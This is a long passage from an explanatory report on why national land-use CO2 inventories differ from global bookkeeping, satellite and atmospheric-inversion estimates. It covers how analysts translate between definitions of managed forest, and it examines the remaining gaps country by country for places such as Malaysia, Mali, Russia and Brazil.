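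Comparing years is riskier than comparing places because space agencies replace their satellites and mapping teams improve their software, so the same clearing may be easier to detect in 2020 than in 2005. For 2001–2010, another satellite dataset, covering tropical forests, shows 61.4% more deforested area than Global Forest Change, the tree-loss maps behind the model. This difference disappears after 2010. If the tropical dataset is right, Global Forest Change missed about 38% of the clearing in the first decade. Its maps would then show a false rise of about 61% even if farmers had cleared forest at a constant pace.

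This matters for a disagreement that Melo and colleagues found. In the satellite-based Global Forest Watch model, deforestation emissions rise over the past two decades and forests as a whole are a shrinking sink. In the inventories and bookkeeping models, deforestation emissions are stable or slightly falling and the sink is roughly steady. Some of the rise could well be real, since inventories and bookkeeping models also have gaps. But these maps alone can't justify accusing a country of hiding an upward trend. That would require checking the same area with a method that stayed the same throughout.

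Datasets of fire emissions, which also rely on satellites, have a similar problem. The carbon budget uses two, which put emissions from January to September 2024 at 5.9 and 8.1 billion tonnes of CO2. Both show emissions above average for the year, but by 11% in one and 32% in the other.

### Atmospheric inversions

The fourth method, inversion, uses measurements of the air instead of forest maps or growth curves. Stations around the world measure the concentration of CO2, and some satellites measure it in the whole column of air beneath them. Air that has passed over a growing forest contains slightly less CO2 than it did before. An inversion uses many such differences to work out where CO2 entered or left the air.

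The calculation has four parts:

1. The analysts start with a first guess at the fluxes for every region and period.
2. A transport model, which simulates winds and mixing, calculates the concentration that each instrument should have measured if the guess were right.
3. The analysts compare the calculated concentrations with the measured ones.
4. They adjust the fluxes to shrink the mismatch, moving further from the first guess where they had less confidence in it.

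Researchers who use atmospheric inversions treat fossil-fuel emissions as known and assign the rest to land and ocean. The Global Carbon Budget 2025 includes fourteen inversion systems. Six use only surface measurements, five use only satellite data, and three use both. Researchers test the results against data from more than 50 aircraft measurement programmes, though flights are sparse over the tropics and the southern hemisphere.

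On average, the fourteen systems estimate that land absorbs a net 4.8 billion tonnes a year. Their spread of 1.1 billion tonnes is the smallest in the table, but it probably understates the uncertainty. The budget adjusts all the results to the same fossil-fuel total, so an error in that total would shift every result the same way and leave the spread unchanged. The total's uncertainty is 1.8 billion tonnes, which is larger than the spread.

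Inversions also cannot distinguish a planted forest from a wild one, or deforestation from drought, and their estimates become less certain as the area shrinks. If a station measures less CO2 than the model predicted, stronger uptake in either of two upwind regions could explain it, and the station's data alone are not enough to determine which. Inversions therefore tend to offset a larger sink in one region with a smaller sink or a source in another. They put the land sink north of 30°N at 5.5 ± 1.5 billion tonnes a year, compared with 3.3 ± 1.1 billion in the vegetation models, but they give a small source in the tropics where the vegetation models give a small sink. For South America as a whole, the inversions give a source of 0.4 ± 1.8 billion tonnes, so the continent could be either gaining or losing carbon.

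### Shared inputs

None of the four methods simply restates a country's land-use total, but each has some connection to official figures or to the other methods.

Bookkeeping models are connected to government reports through the land-use data they use. Grassi and colleagues describe the three models in use in 2022. One used only data from the FAO, which relies largely on what governments report. OSCAR used FAO data and a historical reconstruction called LUH2, and BLUE used LUH2 alone. But LUH2 itself draws on FAO statistics for farmland and timber, so BLUE also depended on them indirectly. The budget has since dropped the line of models that used only FAO data, which reduces the dependence, but part of its estimate for drained peat still comes from the FAO.

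For example, if a government reports to the FAO that it lost 50,000 hectares of forest when it lost 100,000, the same mistake can lower both its inventory and a bookkeeping estimate, and the two would then agree. They would still use independent carbon densities and growth curves, so a comparison could catch a mistake in those.

Global Forest Watch has the opposite pattern. It takes forest areas from satellites, but it follows IPCC methods and uses some of the IPCC's default factors, which countries working at tier 1 also use. When such a country's forest sink matches the satellite model's, both estimates may use the same growth rate. The match would then be some evidence for the area but very little for the growth rate. The areas are mostly independent, since few countries use ready-made global maps in their inventories.

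Inversions are probably the most independent method for land, but they need a fossil-fuel total, and the budget's total relies on developed countries' official submissions to the UNFCCC where it has them. If a country understated its emissions from coal, the missing CO2 would still be in the air, and an inversion would attribute it to land or ocean. An error in one part of the official accounts would then appear as a discrepancy in another. Eight of the fourteen inversion systems also take their first guess at the ocean flux from products or models that the budget uses for its own ocean estimate.

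The vegetation models use no inventory data in their natural-sink runs, but they share weather records, which are poor over some of the places that matter most. In the Congo basin, which has few weather stations, two widely used climate datasets led to very different carbon results for 2024. The budget includes a model only if it roughly matches observations from the 1990s, so agreement with atmospheric data from that decade is not an independent test of the model.

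One comparison depends less on these shared inputs. Estimates based on observed vegetation put total land-use emissions from 1901 to 2012 at about 570 ± 180 billion tonnes of CO2. For the same period, the bookkeeping models give 660 billion tonnes and the vegetation models 440 billion. Both fall within the range, so the observations support the general size of the estimates but are too uncertain to show which kind of model is better.

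### What the growth of CO2 in the air can test

The most accurate measurement in this whole field is the yearly increase of CO2 in the atmosphere. Over 2015–2024 it averaged 20.5 billion tonnes a year, with an uncertainty below 0.1 billion. All the CO2 that people emit has to stay in the air or go into the ocean or the land. Subtracting the first two from fossil-fuel emissions therefore gives the net uptake by all land:

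net land uptake = fossil-fuel emissions − growth in the air − ocean uptake

35.9 − 20.5 − 11.7 = 3.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year

The uncertainty is about 2.2 billion tonnes, nearly all of it from the fossil-fuel and ocean terms. Measuring oxygen as well as CO2 provides a further check. Burning fuel consumes oxygen and growing plants release it, while CO2 that dissolves in the sea takes no oxygen with it, so the two measurements together help to separate land uptake from ocean uptake. This method gives a net land uptake of 2.6 ± 2.9 billion tonnes.

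The ground-based models can now face a real test. The vegetation models have a natural sink of 8.8 billion tonnes and the bookkeeping models have emissions of 5.0 billion, which leaves a net uptake of 3.8 billion. This fits the atmosphere very well. (The inventories' total of 3.4 billion looks close too, but it covers only managed land and an earlier period.)

But the test applies only to the difference between the two figures. Emissions of 8 billion tonnes and a natural sink of 11.7 billion would fit equally well, as would 2 and 5.7. Friedlingstein and colleagues warn that the near-perfect balance of the last decade could come from errors that cancel. Their corrections to the land and ocean sinks produced that balance, but they probably weren't chosen just to make the sums balance, because they also raised the accumulated mismatch since 1959 from 62 to 136 billion tonnes.

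The budget balances much less well over single years. For 2024, the sinks and the growth in atmospheric CO2 add up to 6.2 billion tonnes more than all emissions. Much of this mismatch seems to be due to timing. Surface stations measured growth of 28.9 billion tonnes that year, while a satellite method gave 24.9 billion, probably because CO2 released in the tropics late in 2023 took time to reach the stations. Using the satellite figure reduces the mismatch to about 2.2 billion tonnes. Such delays have almost no effect on ten-year totals.

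The constraint could also loosen as scientists learn more about the other terms. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives the ocean sink for 2025 an uncertainty of 2.6 billion tonnes, up from 1.5 billion for 2024 in the previous edition. If a similar uncertainty applied to the ten-year average, the uncertainty in net land uptake would rise from about 2.2 to 3.2 billion tonnes.

The global total is almost no help in checking a single country's inventory. CO2 mixes through the atmosphere within about a year, after which a tonne from Indonesia is indistinguishable from a tonne from Canada. If one government left 100 million tonnes out of its inventory, the omission would be less than a twentieth of the uncertainty in net land uptake. A discrepancy large enough to detect would show only that some figure was wrong, possibly the one for the ocean. To find the country responsible, analysts would need regional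 inversions, which have the wide ranges described above, or one of the ground-based methods.

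## Bringing the estimates to the same definitions

Melo and colleagues make the bookkeeping and satellite estimates comparable with the national inventories in two steps. They first sort all the estimates, including the inventories, into the same five classes. They then adjust the models' forest class to cover what countries count as human-caused.

### Sorting fluxes into five classes

The classes are forest, deforestation, organic soils, harvested wood products and other land uses. Countries report emissions from cleared forest under the land's new use, and emissions from peat and other organic soils can appear under any of the six land categories. Collecting these emissions is most of the work of sorting an inventory into the classes.

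Analysts split the bookkeeping models' total into four categories. They count permanent clearing under deforestation; regrowth, logging and the decay of wood products under forest; peat drainage and peat fires under organic soils; and changes such as pasture becoming cropland under other land uses. The Global Forest Watch model's developers overlay a map of the main causes of tree loss. They count losses to commodity farming and towns under deforestation, and losses from logging and wildfire, along with all of the model's removals, under forest.

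Shifting cultivation is harder to classify. Both independent estimates count the first clearing of primary forest as deforestation and put the later cycles of cropping and regrowth under forest. Countries rarely mention shifting cultivation in their inventories. Melo and colleagues think countries probably report it under forest that remains forest, but they describe this as a broad assumption that needs checking country by country. Where the assumption is wrong, an inventory and a model could give different figures for deforestation even if their totals matched.

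This first step only moves fluxes between classes, so each total stays the same. Some mismatches remain because the bookkeeping models don't separate wood products from forest, and Global Forest Watch cannot yet separate peat emissions from deforestation. To compare all three sources, Melo and colleagues therefore use a combined "forest-related" figure. It consists of forest and deforestation, plus Indonesia's emissions from organic soils, which come largely from cleared forest.

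### Aligning the forest class

Bookkeeping models leave out the growth that indirect effects cause on managed forest. Vegetation models estimate that growth, so analysts can add it:

translated forest flux = bookkeeping forest flux + natural sink on managed forest

The natural sink is the average of 17 vegetation models. Analysts lay a map of managed forest over the models' results and keep only the part of the sink that falls inside it. For 2001–2023, in billion tonnes of CO2 a year, the published figures imply:

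−0.7 + (−6.3) = −7.0

The satellite model needs the opposite correction, because it already includes this growth but also covers unmanaged forest:

translated forest flux = satellite forest flux − flux on unmanaged forest

−9.1 − (−2.2) = −6.9

The other classes stay as they were after sorting, because the definitions differ mainly over forest.

The sink added to the bookkeeping models comes from vegetation models. Grassi and colleagues note that these models' runs treat all forest as natural and don't explicitly simulate forest growing back after people cut it. Much managed forest is regrowing in this way, so the models may misjudge how strongly it responds to extra CO2. Any such error would not be visible in the average sink.

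The correction also assumes that each inventory captures the full indirect effect. The IPCC report of the 2024 expert meeting says that tier 1 methods probably don't, because their default growth factors come from measurements that are sometimes several decades old, and CO2 has risen since. Canada's inventory uses more advanced methods but also leaves out most of the recent indirect effect. Adding the full natural sink overcorrects for countries whose inventories omit part of the effect.

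### Mapping managed forest

Both corrections require analysts to know where a country's managed forest is, and most countries don't supply a map. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) therefore produce a substitute for the whole world, in three stages:

1. They combine satellite maps of tree cover in 2000 with maps of later losses and gains.
2. They decide how dense tree cover must be to count as forest in each country. They consider thresholds between 10% and 80% and choose the one that brings the mapped area closest to the forest area that the country reported to the FAO.
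3. They separate managed from unmanaged forest, using whatever the country has disclosed.

For the 41 countries that treat all their forest as managed, the third stage requires no work. For Brazil, Canada and the United States, the researchers can use national maps. Russia and most developing countries either provide no map or don't make clear whether they apply the managed land rule. For these countries, the researchers treat all forest as managed except "intact forest landscapes", which are large tracts where satellite images show no sign of human activity.

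The Global Forest Watch team groups countries in the same way but uses different maps. In the tropics, it treats primary humid forest as unmanaged. If trees there are later cleared for commodity farming, the team reclassifies the area as managed and counts the loss as deforestation. The two translated estimates can therefore be based on different boundaries between managed and unmanaged land in the same country, which accounts for some of the disagreement between them.

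When analysts use intact forest as a stand-in for unmanaged forest, they are guessing what a government would have declared. The guess can easily be wrong, because a forest that looks untouched in satellite images may still count as managed. Brazil counts its protected indigenous lands as managed, for example, and analysts know this only because Brazil supplies a map.

Sometimes the analysts override a country's own description. Colombia declares all its forest managed but leaves out the yearly growth of natural forest, for which it lacks data. Melo and colleagues therefore treated Colombia as a country where the boundary between managed and unmanaged forest is unclear, which removes intact forest from the comparison. This makes sense if the aim is to match what Colombia counts, but it also hides part of an omission that an independent check should reveal.

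### What remains of the gap

The table gives averages for 2001–2023 from Melo and colleagues, in billion tonnes of CO2 a year. "Sorted" figures are those after the first step, and "translated" figures are those after both steps. The bookkeeping figure for organic soils and the translated bookkeeping total follow from the other figures by subtraction.

| Class | Inventories | Bookkeeping, sorted | Bookkeeping, translated | Satellite, sorted | Satellite, translated |
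|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | −7.3 | −0.7 | −7.0 | −9.1 | −6.9 |
| Deforestation | +3.6 | +4.2 | +4.2 | +3.3 | +3.3 |
| Organic soils | +0.8 | +0.9 | +0.9 | in deforestation | in deforestation |
| Wood products | −0.2 | in forest | in forest | not included | not included |
| Other land uses | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | not covered | not covered |
| **Total** | **−3.4** | **+4.7** | **−1.6** | n/a | n/a |
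| Forest-related | −3.2 | +3.9 | −2.5 | −5.8 | −3.5 |

The gap between the bookkeeping models and the inventories falls by 78%, from 8.1 to 1.8 billion tonnes. For forest-related fluxes, the satellite model goes from 2.7 billion tonnes below the inventories to 0.3 billion below. The two independent estimates also converge, from 9.7 billion tonnes apart, when one shows a large source and the other a large sink, to 1.0 billion apart.

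Only 0.3 billion of the remaining 1.8 billion tonnes is in the forest class. Deforestation and other land uses account for about 0.6 billion tonnes each, and the second step doesn't change either amount. Differences in definitions may still explain part of the remainder, for instance if countries and models classify shifting cultivation differently, but adding a larger or smaller natural sink would be the wrong way to remove it.

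Grassi and colleagues had reported a much smaller remainder, 0.3 billion tonnes, in 2023. Before the second step, the bookkeeping models' forest figure was 3.5 billion tonnes above the inventories'. That step added a sink of 6.4 billion tonnes, which put the models' figure 2.9 billion below. The totals agreed closely only because the models were also 3.2 billion tonnes higher across the other classes. In the newer comparison, the totals match less well but the forest figures match much better. Both comparisons use the same basic method, so the size of the remainder alone is a poor guide to how well a translation has worked.

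### Why the gap grew

Researchers first measured the gap between inventories and global models in 2018, putting it at about 4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries’ climate progress* (2021) gave about 5.5 billion, using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land together to project future emissions. Grassi and colleagues found 6.7 billion tonnes with bookkeeping models, and Melo and colleagues 8.1 billion. Lamb and colleagues give about 8.9 billion a year for the ten years to 2023.

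These figures cover different years and partly different models, but most of the recent growth in the gap comes from the inventories. Between the 2023 and 2026 comparisons, the average of the bookkeeping models hardly changed, from a source of 4.8 billion tonnes to 4.7 billion. The inventories' sink grew from 1.9 to 3.4 billion tonnes, as Russia revised its figures and developing countries reported more fully.

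Better reporting therefore widened the gap, because it added forest growth that the models largely classify as natural. Someone who followed the gap without adjusting for the difference in definitions might have suspected that countries were exaggerating more every year.

### From reconciling to translating

Governments' concern about the gap led the IPCC to decide in January 2024, at a session in Istanbul, to hold an expert meeting on "Reconciling Anthropogenic Land Use Emissions". In July, 111 specialists from 46 countries took part, most of them in Ispra, Italy, and the rest online. They came from the groups that compile inventories, run carbon models and analyse satellite data. Many had never worked with the other groups before, and one participant said in feedback that the meeting should have been held 15 years earlier.

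The participants came to prefer "translate" to "reconcile", the term in the meeting's title, because reconciling two figures suggests that only one should be kept. A discussion group of modellers, compilers and satellite specialists broadly agreed that full alignment would be impossible. It instead recommended a "Rosetta Stone approach", an image the 2021 paper had already used for its adjustment. The IPCC report treats both definitions as valid for their own purposes.

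Inventory compilers also had reasons to resist changing their own estimates. Some participants wanted assurance that the meeting wouldn't lead to new reporting guidance. The IPCC can revise the inventory methods only if the parties to the climate treaty ask it to. Compilers also doubted that a country could ever use observations to verify a split between direct and indirect effects, even if it could calculate one. Model estimates are easier to convert because modellers can simulate each cause separately.

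The modellers' definition is still needed, however, because scientists use it to calculate how much CO2 people can still emit. The IPCC report therefore calls for future assessments to include both the original and the translated results.

According to Melo and colleagues, the approved outline of the next round of IPCC reports, the Seventh Assessment Report, specifies that land-use estimates and scenarios will be consistent with inventory definitions. Lamb and colleagues describe a weaker commitment, under which these estimates and scenarios "will need to consider alignment". The JRC, which hosted the meeting, calls consistency with the inventory definitions "key" in its slides.

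At the meeting, the JRC also presented an early version of the LULUCF Data Hub, the public platform behind Melo and colleagues' figures. The Hub launched in November 2024. For each country, users can download the inventory series, the model estimates before and after translation, and a sheet listing analysts' assumptions about the country's reporting. The JRC keeps old editions online, so anyone can see how a country has revised its figures for past years.

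Other datasets can join the hub if they match the inventory definitions and give estimates for every country. Their developers also have to document the methods in peer-reviewed journals, update the data regularly and publish the code. Atmospheric inversions are one candidate. Melo and colleagues suggest that reviewers of national reports could use the hub for quality control.

The order of updates matters because the translation relies on countries' latest information about their managed land. For the 2024 edition, the model teams used information from the previous round of inventories, but Melo and colleagues compared the results with the new inventories, and several countries had changed or clarified their boundaries between the two rounds. The JRC now plans to publish new inventories in the middle of each year and translated model results at the end, so that modellers can use the current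 boundaries.

### Agreement on the country's terms

Even with current boundaries, a match doesn't establish that an inventory is right. Analysts have adjusted the independent estimate to use the country's own definition and, where possible, its own boundary. They haven't tested whether the definition or the boundary is a good measure of what people have done to the land.

Take an invented country with 10 million hectares of forest, of which the government declares 7 million managed. Bookkeeping models find that the forest is a source of 5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, and vegetation models find a natural sink of 2 tonnes per hectare. The translated estimate, in million tonnes, is:

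5 − (7 × 2) = −9

The government then declares all 10 million hectares managed:

5 − (10 × 2) = −15

The inventory's sink also grows, because the compiler now counts uptake on another 3 million hectares, although nothing in the forest has changed. Because the translated estimate changes with the boundary, it could agree with the inventory as closely as before, and comparing the two would not reveal a problem with the new boundary.

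The JRC's map also depends on government reports, because the JRC tunes the forest area in each country to the figure the government gave the FAO. If a government overstates its forest area, the map may include sparsely wooded land as forest to get closer to that figure. The 10% minimum for tree cover limits this adjustment, so a claim to have forest across a desert would still conflict with the map.

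Agreement does provide some evidence, because analysts take the boundary but not the amount of carbon from the country. The vegetation models estimate the natural sink without using the growth rates in national inventories, and nobody adjusted that estimate to produce a match, so the translated forest figure could have been far from −7.3 billion tonnes. The satellite model gives nearly the same figure using a different method. If a large country doubled the forest growth rate in its inventory without changing the boundary, the comparison would have a reasonable chance of revealing it.

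The same distinction should apply to training compute, although this is an inference from the land-use case. If a developer and an analyst both exclude trial runs, a match between their figures can support the developer's arithmetic for the main run but not its decision to leave the trial runs out. Someone other than the developer would have to judge that decision against the rules.

### A referee's objections

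In September 2026, an anonymous referee for the journal *Earth System Science Data* called the work by Melo and colleagues an important contribution but raised several concerns. One was that the work did not quantify the uncertainty from sorting the fluxes, aligning the definitions and filling gaps in the inventories. The referee asked for uncertainty ranges in the results and a discussion of how different definitions of managed land would change the translated figures.

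This seems a serious problem for the remaining gap of 1.8 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Budget gives the natural sink on all land an uncertainty of about a third of its size. If the same proportion applied to the 6.3 billion tonnes that the translation adds, the uncertainty would be about 2 billion tonnes, which is more than the remaining gap even before counting any error in the inventories or the bookkeeping models. The true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large as it appears.

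Melo and colleagues looked for places where several datasets converge after translation into the same definitions, rather than comparing uncertainty ranges. This is a reasonable way to choose which countries to investigate first, but it cannot show whether a given gap is larger than chance or measurement error would produce.

The referee also warned against treating inventories as the truth and the remaining differences as error or bias. The objection is only partly fair, because Melo and colleagues list inaccurate inventories among the possible causes, alongside inaccurate models and faulty translation. But all three are inaccuracies, and the list has no obvious category for a difference that persists because two sound methods still measure slightly different things.

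The referee also asked for explicit equations for both steps and a milder description than "excellent global agreement", since national differences in opposite directions may offset each other in the global total. The referee pointed out that the managed-forest map and the satellite model use different thresholds for what counts as forest. The satellite model requires more than 30% canopy cover everywhere, while the map's threshold varies by country. As of 9 November 2026, the journal's discussion page showed no reply from the authors.

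### Carbon budgets and net zero

The choice of definition also affects how countries' emissions count against the remaining carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Scientists calculate this budget assuming that land and ocean will keep absorbing part of these emissions. If a country then counts its forests' response to extra CO2 as its own removal, the same uptake is counted twice, once in the larger budget and once in the country's lower reported emissions.

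Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year from burning fuel, and its managed forests absorb 100 million tonnes a year because of the extra CO2 in the air. Its inventory shows net-zero emissions, but the country still emits 100 million tonnes by the definition used for the carbon budget. According to the IPCC report, net-zero CO2 emissions stop CO2-induced warming only if the removals counted exclude uptake from such indirect effects.

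If all countries together reported net zero while managed forests were still taking up 6.3 billion tonnes a year through the natural sink, the world would be emitting 6.3 billion tonnes by the models' definition, more than a sixth of current fossil-fuel emissions. Lamb and colleagues find that emissions of all greenhouse gases over 2014–2023 averaged 44.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year under the convention used to track national progress, and 54.5 billion under the convention that matches the models' scenarios. Most of the difference comes from land use.

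These totals matter for the Global Stocktake, the Paris Agreement's periodic review of collective progress, because countries' reports define land-use emissions differently from the scenarios that set the benchmarks. Grassi and colleagues warn that, without an adjustment, progress would look better than it is. One remedy is to convert the benchmarks to the countries' definition, which makes them stricter. In *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways*, the conversion lowers cumulative emissions until net zero by 120–192 billion tonnes of CO2 in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C.

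Converting the scenarios also moves the date of net zero earlier, by one to five years in those that limit warming to 1.5°C. The expected temperatures stay the same, because the conversion only changes which uptake is counted in the human total. Countries would have to reach net zero earlier by their own accounting to achieve what the original scenario describes.

The conversion cannot be a fixed number of tonnes, because extra growth from CO2 depends on the concentration continuing to rise, and warming increasingly reduces that growth. In the 1.5°C scenarios, the difference between the two definitions shrinks to almost zero in the 2050s or 2060s. A country that had relied on the extra growth to balance its fossil emissions would then report higher emissions, even if it had kept its forests and burned no more fuel than before.

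Participants at the IPCC meeting disagreed about how much this matters now. Some argued that countries are far from meeting even their targets under the inventory definition, and that meeting them would still greatly reduce climate change. Others replied that the problem is more pressing for individual countries, since some could already claim to be climate neutral while emitting substantial amounts of fossil CO2. Both points seem right. The choice of definition has little effect on whether the world should cut emissions now, but it greatly affects whether a heavily forested country can claim to be climate neutral.

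Allen, Frame and colleagues propose a stricter standard in *Geological Net Zero and the need for disaggregated accounting for carbon sinks* (2024). For every tonne of CO2 still emitted from fossil sources, someone would have to return a tonne permanently to the solid Earth. Forest growth that happens anyway would no longer cancel fossil fuel emissions. Allen and colleagues still want countries to look after existing sinks, because the climate depends on forests continuing to absorb carbon. The University of Reading's *Redefining net zero will not stop global warming* uses Britain as an example of what countries might owe one another. Because Britain has large past emissions and limited natural sinks, it has implicitly committed other countries to maintaining their sinks for decades after it reaches net zero.

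Allen and colleagues also want countries to report on different categories of managed land separately and set separate targets for them. This would be easier than splitting direct from indirect effects. A compiler who already has separate figures for new plantations and long-protected forest could publish both, which would show how much of a country's sink comes from forest that was already standing.

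## Explaining the differences that remain, country by country

Worldwide, the translated bookkeeping estimate for forests and deforestation is only 0.7 billion tonnes of CO2 a year above the inventories, but much larger national differences cancel out in that figure. Melo and colleagues found that the models show more uptake or lower emissions than the inventory in 74 countries, by 2.5 billion tonnes in total, and less uptake or higher emissions in the other 111, by 3.3 billion. If their signs are ignored, the national differences add up to 5.8 billion tonnes, about eight times the global difference. Even more cancels out in the satellite model, where differences of 3.0 billion tonnes in 96 countries and 2.7 billion in the opposite direction in 89 leave a global gap of 0.3 billion.

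A few countries account for most of the difference. In 19 countries, at least one of the two independent estimates differs from the inventory by more than 100 million tonnes a year, and in 14 of those, both do. In a 2026 presentation, Melo and colleagues gave slightly larger global gaps (1.1 billion tonnes for the bookkeeping models and 0.5 billion for the satellite model) but also counted 14 countries where both estimates differ from the inventory.

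The table shows eleven of the 19 countries. The figures, from Melo and colleagues, are yearly averages for the forest class in 2001–2023, in million tonnes of CO2.

| Country | Inventory | Bookkeeping, translated | Satellite, translated | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | −240 | −80 | −20 | Implausibly fast growth in the inventory |
| Mali | −230 | +3 | −1 | Too much land counted as forest |
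| Namibia | −120 | about 0 | about 0 | Too much land counted as forest |
| Venezuela | −300 | −50 | −70 | Outdated boundary in the translation |
| Guyana | −150 | −20 | about 0 | Outdated boundary in the translation |
| Brazil | −310 | −140 | −660 | Different growth factors, at least for the satellite model |
| Nigeria | +250 | −40 | −50 | Unclear reporting |
| Canada | −90 | −300 | −220 | Translation adds growth that the inventory omits |
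| Russia | −1,360 | −880 | −1,050 | Possibly the map of managed forest |
| China | −710 | −680 | −490 | Falling sink in the satellite model only |
| United States | −870 | −630 | −660 | Unknown |

### Where the fault could be

Melo and colleagues consider three explanations for each country. The inventory may be wrong because the compiler left out a type of land or a carbon pool, or used a wrong figure for area or growth. The model may be wrong for similar reasons. The translation between them may also be wrong, usually because the analysts misjudged which forest the country counts. More than one of these can be true, and Melo and colleagues offer their country discussions as a starting point rather than an explanation.

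An analyst can start by breaking the remaining difference into parts. In Côte d'Ivoire, the inventory and the two estimates give similar forest sinks of 30 to 50 million tonnes, but the inventory puts emissions from deforestation at 160 million tonnes and the estimates put them at 70 and 10 million. Rechecking how fast the country's trees grow would therefore do little to explain the gap. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the inventory has 560 million tonnes from deforestation and the estimates have 400 and 210 million. Both countries declare more emissions than outsiders find, so an analyst who looked only for under-reporting would miss these differences.

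### Too much carbon per hectare

If the disagreement is over the forest sink, the analyst can divide the sink by the forest's area. Grassi and colleagues treat a national forest sink as implausible if it exceeds 10 tonnes of CO2 per hectare a year over more than a million hectares. They based the threshold on the spread among countries, the IPCC's default factors and their own judgement. They set the minimum area to allow for fast-growing plantations, which rarely cover a million hectares. Among developing countries with plausible sinks, the average was 1.9 tonnes.

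Malaysia fails the test clearly:

240 million tonnes ÷ 17 million hectares ≈ 14 tonnes per hectare

The result for Mali depends on which official area the analyst uses. Mali reported 63 million hectares of forest to the UNFCCC in 2023 but 13 million to the FAO for its 2020 assessment:

230 ÷ 63 ≈ 3.7 tonnes per hectare

230 ÷ 13 ≈ 18 tonnes per hectare

Melo and colleagues reject the sink despite the first result. The larger area would cover half of Mali and contradicts both satellite data and the FAO figure. Mali also assumes that this forest adds 6.8 tonnes of dry matter per hectare a year, a rate it takes from "Tropical Mixed Hardwoods". Namibia, another dry country, uses 0.4 tonnes for forest and 0.8 for woodland.

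Namibia's growth rates are therefore modest, and its sink is only 1.8 tonnes per hectare. The problem is again the area, since Namibia counts 66 million of its 82 million hectares as managed forest. That area includes land where bush has spread and thickened enough to meet the national definition of forest. Some of the uptake on this land could well be real, because thickening bush stores carbon. The 2026 presentation adds a practical reason for counting grassland as forest, noting that Namibia's reporting mentions limitations of the IPCC's inventory software.

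Mali and Namibia failed the test in the 2022 compilation, at 14 to 18 tonnes per hectare, but both pass with the areas they now report. A country can therefore pass by reporting more land, intentionally or not, so the test is only as reliable as the reported area. Grassi and colleagues had no similar test for countries that overstate emissions or understate removals, and they warn that a sink below the threshold isn't necessarily accurate.

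The test can also help analysts choose between a country's own reports. The Central African Republic's 2021 climate pledge reported a forest sink of 700 million tonnes a year, or about 35 tonnes per hectare. Grassi and colleagues considered that impossible and used the 300 million tonnes from the country's 2016 pledge instead. That was still 15 tonnes per hectare, so they flagged the figure. A 2015 report had given the country's total land sink as 1.7 billion tonnes, half of what all inventories together now show.

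Malaysia's inventory has a second problem, which the test cannot detect. It includes no emissions from deforestation, and the country's transparency report says that cropland has not expanded into forest since 1990. The bookkeeping models estimate 60 million tonnes a year from deforestation, and the satellite model estimates 180 million, mostly from commodity farming. The satellite figure may be too high, because felling an old oil palm plantation to replant it can look like clearing a forest. But for Malaysia's account to be right, nearly all of the clearing in both estimates would have to be an error, which seems unlikely.

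Better inventories would not necessarily improve the global match. If each model's figures for Malaysia, Mali and Namibia replaced the countries' own, the bookkeeping gap would shrink from 0.7 to roughly 0.1 billion tonnes, but the satellite gap would grow from 0.3 to about 1 billion. The satellite gap would grow because the large sinks these three countries report currently offset countries where the satellite model shows more uptake than the inventory does.

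### Boundaries from an older report

The translations used boundaries from countries' previous reports. Those from Argentina and Venezuela were unclear, so the modellers assumed that only intact or primary forest was unmanaged.

For Argentina, this assumption included far too much forest. The country now reports 1 million hectares as managed and 47 million as unmanaged, so its inventory shows a forest sink close to zero, while the satellite estimate, which covers much more land, shows about 100 million tonnes. Under the same assumption, the translation removed most of Venezuela's forest from the comparison because it is intact or primary, even though Venezuela counts all of its forest as managed.

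Melo and colleagues expect both gaps to narrow once the models use the new boundaries. That seems a safe expectation for Argentina, but a rough calculation suggests that the boundary may explain only part of Venezuela's difference. Worldwide, the bookkeeping translation adds a natural sink of 6.3 billion tonnes on about 3.6 billion hectares of managed forest, or 1.75 tonnes per hectare. At that rate, all 61 million hectares of Venezuelan forest would absorb about 107 million tonnes, while the inventory and the bookkeeping estimate differ by 250 million. Venezuela's tropical forests may absorb more than the world average, but they would have to absorb more than twice as much to explain the whole difference.

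The area is also uncertain, since Venezuela reported 47 million hectares to the FAO. Its government attributes the sink to conservation and reforestation across 65% of the country.

Guyana raises a similar doubt. It also declares all its forest managed, and the models used an older report for it too. But its sink is 8.3 tonnes per hectare, just under the threshold for an implausible figure and more than four times the average for developing countries. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to the boundary could miss an error in the growth rate.

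### Gaps that translation widened

In eight countries, translation moved at least one independent estimate further from the inventory. Both the bookkeeping and satellite estimates moved further away in Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Angola. Only the bookkeeping estimate did so in Colombia, and only the satellite estimate did so in Guyana, Venezuela, Mexico and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Translation can widen a gap without being faulty. Angola's inventory shows almost no net flux from forests, and the bookkeeping models agreed before translation. Adding the natural sink moved their estimate to −200 million tonnes. Angola's report doesn't make clear how much forest growth the inventory includes. If the inventory omits most of it, the original figures were both incomplete and matched by coincidence, and the translation revealed the omission.

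Canada's forest estimates also moved further from the inventory's figure, a sink of 90 million tonnes, for reasons that analysts understand better. The translation changed the bookkeeping estimate from a source of 40 million tonnes to a sink of 300 million, which overshoots the inventory's figure because the inventory omits most indirect effects. The sink in the satellite estimate grew from 170 to 220 million tonnes, probably because removing unmanaged forest also removed the emissions from its fires.

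Russia's difference is harder to explain. Its recent revision doubled the reported sink, from 680 to 1,360 million tonnes a year. The reported sink had been 200 million tonnes smaller than the bookkeeping models' estimate and is now 480 million larger, although researchers had expected newer data to narrow the gap. Before translation, the satellite model's estimate was within 80 million tonnes of the new figure, but translation removed intact forest and left the estimate about 310 million short.

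The first match could be a coincidence, because the untranslated estimate includes forest that Russia does not claim to count. But atmospheric inversions restricted to managed forest also seem to fit the Russian inventory better. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest revisiting the use of intact forest as a stand-in for unmanaged land, ideally using a map from Russia.

### Differences with no clear culprit

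Brazil is one of the few countries whose inventory analysts can examine in detail, because it publishes the underlying maps. In *Mind the gap*, Heinrich, House and colleagues (2023) started with a satellite estimate that showed Brazil's forests absorbing a net 0.2 billion tonnes a year over 2001–2020, while the inventory showed net emissions of 0.8 billion. After they applied the inventory's boundary and other assumptions, the satellite estimate changed to net emissions of 0.6 billion tonnes a year.

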